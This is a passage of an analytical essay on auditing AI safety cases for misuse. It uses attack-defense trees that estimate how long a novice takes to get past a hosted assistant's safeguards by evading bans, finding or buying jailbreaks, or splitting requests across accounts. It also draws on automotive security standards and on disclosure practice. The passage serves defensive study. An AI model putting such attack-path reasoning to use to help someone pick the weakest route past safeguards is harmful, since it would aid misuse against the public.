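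The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try to misuse the model, although an easy method that anyone can find online might well do so. Some harms may need only a few days of access to the model, and the developer probably couldn't respond to those in time. Clymer and colleagues leave these harms as an open problem.

Another weakness is that the only evidence for the one-month response is a set of policies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* points out that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. Clymer and colleagues recommend practicing the response before release. A drill is better evidence than a policy because it shows how long the technical work takes. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a successful drill that may not show what a company would do under pressure,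 when taking the system offline would cost it money.

### Where the tree belongs in the argument

A tree could help most with the claim that only one pathway matters. In the example case, this claim depends on experts' assessment of evaluation results, and a reader can't see which other pathways the experts considered. A tree would list the pathways under an OR node, with the steps of each pathway under an AND node. To rule out a pathway, the developer has to show that novices can't complete one of its steps even with an unguarded assistant, which is an inability argument for that branch. The developer needs a safeguard argument only for the remaining branches, so the tree shows which kind of argument applies to each branch.

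*Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests that the developer could reduce the testing by covering at least the easiest forms of attack. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for the model, which the developer would have to check.

Below the remaining pathway, the tree can show which test supports which step:

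| Part of the tree | Claim in the safety case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative pathways | Only one pathway matters | Capability evaluations without safeguards |
| Step a: keep an account open | The estimated time cost of bans is not too high | Separate test of bans and identity checks |
| Steps b and c: get each kind of help | The main test does not overstate evasion time | Timed red team |
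| Patching as a defense against jailbreaks | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Patching test with variations of a working jailbreak |
| Buying a jailbreak | Testers have the same resources as novices | A check of market prices |
| Evasion times at the root | The uplift estimate is cautious | Calculation from the leaf values |

If the developer had never checked market prices, the purchase would appear in the tree with no evidence next to it, and a reviewer could see the gap at once. A safety case without a tree might omit the purchase.

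Security engineers already build arguments on analyses of attacks. A security assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is secure. ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires one. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, reviewed 51 papers and found 26 approaches to building one. The most common way to divide the main claim into smaller ones is to use the results of a threat, vulnerability, asset or risk analysis. *Arguing Security* recommends that a comprehensive security case include, or at least draw on, an analysis of the threats and the damage successful attacks would do.

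This precedent is better evidence for the structure than for its effectiveness. Mohamad and colleagues found that researchers had done little to validate their approaches. Of the 16 approaches that covered a whole case, five gave no example of the evidence, and fewer than a quarter of the papers had an author from industry. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) are more encouraging about practical use, concluding that writing a security case appears compatible with the usual ways of evaluating security, and that it also helps an organization train people and retain what it has learned.

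In a security assurance case, the analysis of attacks is only an input to the argument. A tree might show that a user gets planning help if the account stays open and a jailbreak works. It gives no evidence that finding a jailbreak takes 18 days or that there is no other way to get the help, and it doesn't establish that the system is safe enough. The developer has to make those claims and support them with evidence.

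In *Attack-Defence Frameworks*, Gabbay, Horne and colleagues treat attack trees as arguments that can defeat one another, and they accept an argument if every argument against it fails. In one example, a lock and a guard protect a building. Nothing prevents an attacker from defeating the lock, but video cameras prevent the attacker from defeating the guard. The guard therefore stops the break-in, and the building counts as secure.

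The method gives a definite answer for any diagram of this kind, but it accepts the cameras only because nothing in the diagram attacks them. If the analyst forgot that a burglar could cut the cables, the building would still count as secure. A safety case that treats the tree as an argument therefore still needs a separate claim that the tree is complete.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also contains a short example case. That example, the cyber template and the case by Clymer and colleagues are illustrations, not records of decisions to release a model, and none of them contains an attack-defense tree. They can't show whether any developer has used such a tree in its own safety case.

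### Four claims about the tree

A safety case that takes numbers from a tree has to support at least four claims about it: that the tree is complete, that its leaf values are sound, that any assumption of independence is justified, and that the tree is up to date. Each claim can face defeaters, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim.

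| Claim | Example of a defeater | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The tree contains every route that matters to the claim it supports. | A partner company offers the model with weaker safeguards, and the tree omits its website. | Rebutting |
| No leaf value makes a step look harder than it is. | The grader missed a quarter of the successful jailbreaks, so the testers seemed slower than they were. | Undermining |
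| Wherever the calculation treats steps or safeguards as independent, they are. | Two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, but they miss the same ones. | Rebutting |
| The tree and its leaf values describe the service as it is now. | The developer has replaced the model since the red team tested it. | Undercutting |

A claim challenged by a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until the developer refutes the defeater or changes the system or the case to deal with it. The missing partner website would leave the evasion time, the uplift estimate and the top claim unsupported, even if the red team had measured everything else correctly.

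Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish. One of the completeness claims in *Safety case template for frontier AI* is true by definition, because the template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and "novel" covers everything that isn't conventional. A developer can make a tree complete in the same way by adding a leaf called "any other route". But the developer can't time a red team on a route that nobody has thought of, so the leaf's value would be a guess. The template has the same difficulty with novel attacks and relies on monitoring to catch them after release.

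The template suggests having outside experts confirm its list of conventional attacks, although governments may keep some methods secret. It assumes several other completeness claims without giving evidence, and it calls this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

The claim about leaf values is easier to support because the developer only has to know that the time the tree gives for a jailbreak isn't too high, even if they don't know the exact time. People could answer the defeater about the grader by rereading a sample of the answers it marked as failures. If they find successful jailbreaks among them, the developer can correct the testers' times and recalculate the tree.

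Independence matters for times as well as for probabilities. Suppose that two steps each take 5 days for half of the attackers and 15 days for the other half. The average total is 20 days whether or not the steps are independent. But a quarter of the attackers finish both steps in 10 days if the steps are independent, and half do if the same attackers are fast at both. In the second case, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the share of attackers who finish in 10 days by a factor of two.

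To keep the tree up to date, the developer could list the events that would make each leaf value invalid, such as a new model version, a new partner or a newly published jailbreak. The cyber template includes a similar procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change. *Attack modeling for system security analysis* (2017) proposes modeling attacks alongside the system, so that analysts can check their coverage and maintain the analysis more easily. If the developer matches each part of the service to a branch of the tree, a new partner website without a branch is easy to spot.

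The developer can't realistically remove all doubt about these four claims, so a reader may want to know how confident it is that they are all true. If it is 90% sure of each and the doubts are independent, it can be only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% sure of all four. Without assuming independence, it can still say that its confidence is at least 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%. If the doubts are independent, it would need to be about 98.7% sure of each claim to be 95% sure of all four. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* does this calculation for a small part of a cyber safety case with seven components, each of which would need 99.3% confidence.

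With such figures, each new claim lowers the total unless the developer is certain of it, so a more thorough case can look less convincing than a careless one. In a study of 19 people who work with safety cases, 13 had a negative opinion of such calculations and only one had a positive opinion. The numbers are more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first than for measuring how safe the assistant is.

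### Whether an uncertain case is worth having

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by researchers in York, argues that AI safety cases use the name of an established method but leave out much of its content. In other industries, a safety case covers a system from its design until it goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument. AI safety cases mostly begin once the model exists, and they argue that it is safe to release because testers found no serious problem. If few of the established methods carry over, safety cases' record in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI. The paper also warns against "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

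The objection applies only partly to the example by Clymer and colleagues. Their case continues after release, with constant testing and a rule for responding, but it takes the model's dangerous capabilities as given. An appendix mentions that a developer could remove harmful material from the training data or try to erase specific knowledge afterward, but the case doesn't require the developer to explain why it did neither.

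A tree would make this omission easier to notice. Every defense in the running example restricts access to a capability that the model already has. Removing training data would add a defense on step b that a jailbreak doesn't counter, because a model that never learned how to help with the planning gives a useless answer even to a user who gets past the classifier. Clymer and colleagues caution that removing data may not work well, because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses, and that current methods of erasing knowledge are fragile. A developer could still record in the tree that it had considered both approaches.

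The York researchers' example case lists controls during development, at release and afterward, but they don't estimate how much risk each one removes or offer another way to calculate the remaining risk. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for AI. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain values, but they argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

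This is a good argument for using the model to find weak points, since a developer might not otherwise have realized that one overlooked jailbreak for sale could raise the estimated uplift from 10 to 100. It is a much weaker argument for trusting the comparison with the threshold. In the example, the uplift is 10,000 × (0.04 − 0.03), so an error of one percentage point in either probability can double it or reduce it to zero. The median forecast in the laboratory trial with novices was off by far more than that.

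*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) expresses its threshold in words for a similar reason. According to the paper, tying test results to a numerical threshold would suggest more rigor than anyone could deliver. The paper also accepts that a threshold in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation, which a developer under pressure to release could use. With a numerical estimate, even one with a wide range, a critic can at least see which value would have to be wrong for the conclusion to change. Basing the claim on the unfavorable end of that range has a drawback, however, because Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious estimates can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

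People also disagree about how writing a safety case affects the writer's judgement. According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, researchers have to make their reasoning explicit and confront failures that ordinary tests might miss, but arguing for safety can also tempt them to look for reasons to believe that the system is safe. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking.

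An attack-defense tree could reduce the temptation, because it starts from the attacker's goal and its builders have to look for ways to reach it. But each route they find can only make the developer's safety case harder to defend. A developer who wants a complete tree should therefore have it built by people who don't also write the safety case, and reward them for the routes they add.

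## What an audit of a tree could check

A reader of a safety case can't repeat the red-team tests or inspect the developer's ban records, so someone with access has to check the tree for them. The car industry and makers of security products already have rules for documenting attack analyses so that outsiders can check them. AI developers have fewer such rules, but an auditor could borrow much of the method from those industries.

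### How the car industry rates attacks

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists the activities that make up threat analysis and risk assessment in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Engineers identify what needs protecting, describe how someone could compromise it (a threat scenario) and rate how bad the consequences would be. They then look for attack paths to that scenario and rate each path's feasibility. Feasibility and impact together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

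An attack path corresponds to a route in an attack-defense tree. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes two ways to find such paths. Engineers can work down from a threat scenario with an attack tree, or up from known vulnerabilities. An auditor can check the tree against known vulnerabilities, because one that fits nowhere in it suggests that the tree is missing a route.

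Each path gets one of four feasibility ratings, from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same scenario, in the standard's example the scenario gets the highest of their ratings. Suppose a thief could unlock a car by copying the key's radio signal (medium), hijacking the owner's phone app (low) or plugging a device into a debugging port (very low). Unlocking the car rates as medium. An extra path can raise this rating but never lower it, which avoids the problem with the complexity rule in the healthcare trees. Like any figure based only on the best path, though, the rating doesn't reflect that a thief who can try several paths is more likely to succeed.

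According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the standard's version of a security assurance case is the cybersecurity case, which draws on documents from the engineering work. A manufacturer that retains a risk because of an assumption records its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. For example, the developer of the hosted assistant might accept the risk from a partner's website because the partner has promised to use the same classifier. If the developer records that promise as a claim, an auditor can ask whether the partner kept it.

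### A score for the attacker's effort

The standard doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but it gives three examples: CVSS scoring, a simpler rating based only on how close the attacker has to be, and attack potential. Attack potential comes from ISO/IEC 18045, the methodology that accompanies the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Analysts give an attack points for each of five factors and add them up. A higher total means the attack takes more effort and is less feasible.

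The table scores three ways of getting planning help past the hosted assistant's safeguards, using illustrative points:

| Factor | Expert finds a jailbreak | Novice finds a jailbreak | Novice uses a published jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (a week) | 17 (six months) | 0 (a day) |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy access) | 1 (easy access) | 1 (easy access) |
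| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 1 |

If totals up to 13 count as high feasibility and 14 to 19 as medium, the attack is highly feasible for the expert and, until someone publishes a jailbreak, moderately feasible for the novice.

With a score like this, the analyst describes what an attacker would need and doesn't have to guess how likely an attack is. An auditor can compare that description with the time and skill that testers needed. Errors add up instead of multiplying, as they do with times, but a mistake of three points in one factor may be enough to change the rating.

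The scores still depend heavily on judgement, such as the decision that an expert's skill is worth as much as several weeks of a novice's time. Very different attacks can also get the same total. If confidential knowledge of a system is worth 7 points, a day's work by a novice with leaked documents scores the same as a week's work by an expert without them, assuming equally easy access. A developer who leaks nothing needs to worry only about the expert, but can't tell the two attacks apart from the total.

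Analysts also have to decide how to score a route with several steps. If they score getting planning help and getting troubleshooting help separately and add the totals, they count the same expertise twice, which repeats the shared-step error. They could instead add up the times and take the highest rating for expertise and for equipment. Yang and colleagues say that judging the feasibility of a whole attack tree directly is "often unreliable", so DefenseWeaver scores each attack method on the five factors. These scores are still judgements, but each one is smaller and easier to audit.

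### 121 problems in an established standard

Meeting a standard doesn't necessarily justify the conclusion people draw from it. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, tested this on the Common Criteria, which specifies the documents a developer must supply, their required contents and what an evaluator must confirm. They rewrote the standard as an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim was that a product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimize risk, and the required documents were at the bottom. Graydon then went through the argument piece by piece, looking for vague terms, hidden assumptions and missing evidence.

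This produced 173 issues. After going back to the text of the standard, they discarded 52. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and most of the other 33 concerned vagueness. Several would apply equally to a tree:

- At the higher levels of evaluation, the source code has to be detailed enough to generate the product, but the standard doesn't demand complete evidence that the delivered product came from that code. The developer of an AI assistant could similarly test one set of safeguards and deploy another.
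- Developers choose which assurance requirements to meet and explain their choice. Under the accompanying methodology, any explanation is acceptable unless it obviously contradicts the rest of the document. An AI developer could choose a convenient definition of "novice" in the same way.
- Evaluators have to confirm that the description of the security problem contains certain elements, but not that it is clear. Two readers of a tree may likewise have different attackers in mind.

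The number 121 is a poor measure of how bad the standard was. One researcher did the work over several weeks and claimed no particular expertise in software security, and Graydon and Kelly knew of no objective way to rate an issue's severity. They also left out the methodology that contains the attack-potential score, so their findings don't count against that score. But a reader who wrote out the reasoning in the Common Criteria still found gaps after several rounds of review and revision. An auditor should likewise write out a tree's reasoning and establish what the tree is meant to prove before checking any of its numbers.

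### What AI developers have to show

In Europe, the main text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Commission, its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to estimating how likely and severe each systemic risk is, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They should use what they learn from modeling a risk to design their tests of the model, and update the analysis with what they observe after release. An attack-defense tree could serve as such a risk model, since every leaf without a value is a candidate for testing.

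The Code also requires that, in addition to the company's own tests, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). A company can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Outside evaluators could supply good leaf values, but testing a model is different from checking a risk analysis, and a company could apparently have its model tested without showing anyone its tree.

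OpenAI has introduced its own safety cases, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes as evidence-based safety arguments. The document requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The review before release would be the natural time to audit a misuse tree. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. That post's guidelines cover model training and the investigation of misalignment incidents, so they offer little help with misuse.

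There is also no agreed standard for auditors. OpenAI has announced support for a California bill on standards for AI auditors and another on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardized claims that anyone could verify or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk that humanity loses control of AI, which there are no settled methods for measuring. Misuse risk is easier to measure. For example, a developer can claim that a typical novice needs at least 25 days to get both kinds of help, and a red team can prove the claim wrong.

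The most specific proposal for misuse is GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026. It makes seven recommendations:

- Developers should test safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and for harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly block. They should also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do once they have (recommendations 1 and 2).
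- They should report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, and not just once per model (recommendation 3).
- They should specify how safeguards will strengthen as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, and how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge (recommendations 4 and 5).
- They should give vetted researchers access to capabilities that they withhold from others, with extra oversight wherever they relax restrictions (recommendations 6 and 7).

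Reporting results separately for each deployment would make the biggest difference to a tree. Suppose getting both kinds of help takes 33 days through the developer's own website and 12 through a partner's. A single figure for the model would be wrong for at least one of the two sites. In a tree, each deployment is a branch under an OR node, so the minimum time is 12 days.

GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. In the running example, such an evaluation would give values for the two kinds of help but not for keeping an account open. GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results for all the safeguards. These would make deployments easier to compare, but they could have the same drawback as the attack-potential total, which doesn't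 show whether an attack takes skill or patience.

### Auditing the running example

Suppose that the developer of the hosted assistant claims that a typical novice needs at least 25 days to get both kinds of help. The tree gives a total of 33 days, using one account and two separate jailbreaks. An auditor starts by asking for the evidence behind each leaf:

| Leaf | Days | What the auditor finds |
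|---|---|---|
| Keep an account open | 5 | Separate test of bans and identity checks |
| Write the planning requests | 2 | Red-team logs |
| Write the troubleshooting requests | 2 | Red-team logs |
| Find a planning jailbreak | 18 | Timed test with five testers |
| Find a troubleshooting jailbreak | 6 | One expert's estimate |

Besides confirming that a document exists for each leaf, the auditor should recalculate the values from the raw logs, include the testers who never succeeded, and reread some of the answers that the grader marked as failures. If everything matches, the numbers come from the tests the developer cites. They may still be too high if the testers were less capable or less persistent than real attackers.

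The auditor then finds out which steps an attacker can do once and reuse, and recalculates the total with separate software. If the red-team logs show that one jailbreak usually works for both kinds of help, the total is 27 days instead of 33, and the claim of 25 days still holds. If the tree used probabilities, the auditor would also need evidence that the steps are independent. If the two calculations agree, an arithmetic error is unlikely, but both would give the same wrong answer if the tree omitted an attack route.

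Next, the auditor varies the values with the weakest evidence. The obvious candidate is the expert's estimate of 6 days, but even if the true value were zero, the total would still be 27 days. The planning jailbreak matters much more:

| Days to find a planning jailbreak | Total with a separate troubleshooting jailbreak | Total if one jailbreak does both |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 33 | 27 |
| 16 | 31 | 25 |
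| 10 | 25 | 19 |

If one jailbreak works for both kinds of help, the claim fails if the typical time to find it is below 16 days, and five testers are too few to distinguish 16 days from 18. So the auditor should ask for more testers on the planning jailbreak rather than for a better estimate from the expert. If a claim holds throughout the range, errors within that range won't make it fail, but the auditor may have chosen too narrow a range.

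To look for missing routes, the auditor asks a second team to build its own tree. The team gets a description of the service, the claim and the definition of a novice, but doesn't see the developer's tree. Suppose the team finds that a novice can buy a planning jailbreak with 9 days' worth of effort and money. The total is then 5 + 2 + 9 + 2 + 6 = 24 days, and the claim fails. If the purchased jailbreak also works for troubleshooting, the total falls to 18 days.

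If the second team finds nothing new, the auditor should check how much of the developer's tree that team rediscovered. A team that found only 3 of the developer's 12 routes would probably have missed a thirteenth. If the team found most of them, capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of how many routes are missing from the tree, though both teams may have overlooked the same ones.

Published lists of weaknesses provide another check, as known vulnerabilities do for cars. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the limitations of each type of safeguard. One limitation it lists is that an attacker may get past a filter by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless or by spreading the parts across several accounts. The running example has no such step. Adding one would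 give the attacker an alternative to finding a jailbreak, but it would also increase the cost of step a, because the attacker would need more than one account.

The auditor must also check whether the live service has the safeguards the red team tested. SecureBio, a group that assesses the biological risks of AI models, tests versions as close as possible to those the developer will deploy, including their tools and safeguards. After release, an auditor could resend recorded attacks. Suppose the safeguards blocked 190 of 200 attacks in the original test. When the auditor resends all 200, the developer's website blocks 188 and a partner's blocks 130. The difference between 190 and 188 could easily be chance, but the partner's site clearly has weaker safeguards and needs its own leaf values.

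Even a perfect match would show only that the live safeguards handle these attacks as well as the tested safeguards did. The developer may have trained the classifier on the recorded attacks, which would make it block them more reliably than new ones, so the auditor should keep some attacks secret from the developer. Resending single requests also can't test account bans, which depend on what a user does over several days.

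Finally, the auditor compares the tree's update log with the developer's other records, such as model releases, partner contracts and bounty reports. Suppose someone published a planning jailbreak on March 3 and the developer patched it on April 20, but the tree gave 18 days for that leaf throughout. For those 48 days, a novice could have skipped the search and finished in 15 days, or in 9 if the jailbreak worked for both kinds of help. The developer would also have broken a rule to respond within one month, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' example.

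The log should keep the old values as well as the new ones. If a leaf value went up each time the total fell short of 25 days, the auditor should ask what new evidence justified each increase. A complete log shows that the developer responded to the changes it noticed, but it has no entry for a jailbreak that an attacker found and kept secret.

### Publishing a tree without writing a guide

A complete tree would be useful to attackers because it lists ways to reach a harmful goal and its leaf values show which is easiest. But if the developer publishes only the tree's conclusion, outside experts can't point out a missing route.

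The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests a compromise. Its recommendations are for biological safety evaluations, and divide information into what to publish, what to share with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and what to keep private. A "fully specified threat model", which is the closest item to a complete tree, belongs with the trusted networks, or should remain mostly private if the threat is very severe. For a misuse tree, the division might be:

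| Who sees it | Parts of the tree |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The claim, the definition of the attacker, the types of safeguard, the test methods and their limitations, and the auditor's conclusion |
| Trusted networks | The steps, the routes and most of the leaf values |
| The developer, the auditor and relevant agencies | Working jailbreaks and details of which part of the service is easiest to attack |

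The Forum would allow wider sharing of a specific vulnerability once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous capability, because there is less to exploit. By that reasoning, a developer could publish more about the branches it has ruled out with inability arguments. The developer would still need to be careful, since a branch that is too difficult for a novice may give a skilled attacker ideas.

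Developers can publish their test methods more easily than attack routes. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developed with 23 experts. The standard covers what developers test, how they run the tests and how the results affect their decisions. A developer could describe its red-team tests in the same way without listing any jailbreaks.

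Summary figures can still help attackers. If the developer reports 33 days for its own website and 12 for the partner's, as GovAI's recommendation implies, attackers learn which one to target. The Frontier Model Forum warns against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models for the same reason. The developer could give both figures to the auditor immediately and publish them after fixing the partner's safeguards. Until then, it shouldn't publish the 33-day figure alone, because readers would assume it applied to the whole service.

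Public evidence can be misleading even when every published statement is true. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review is about misalignment, but a published misuse tree would also make safeguards look stronger than they are if the developer had removed the branches where they did worst.

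An auditor who sees the whole tree can warn readers about this without revealing what is missing, if the contract allows it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it made no redactions. Anthropic could also redact non-public information from a later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. An auditor of a misuse tree with the same right could say that the published branches support a minimum of 33 days but the full tree does not.
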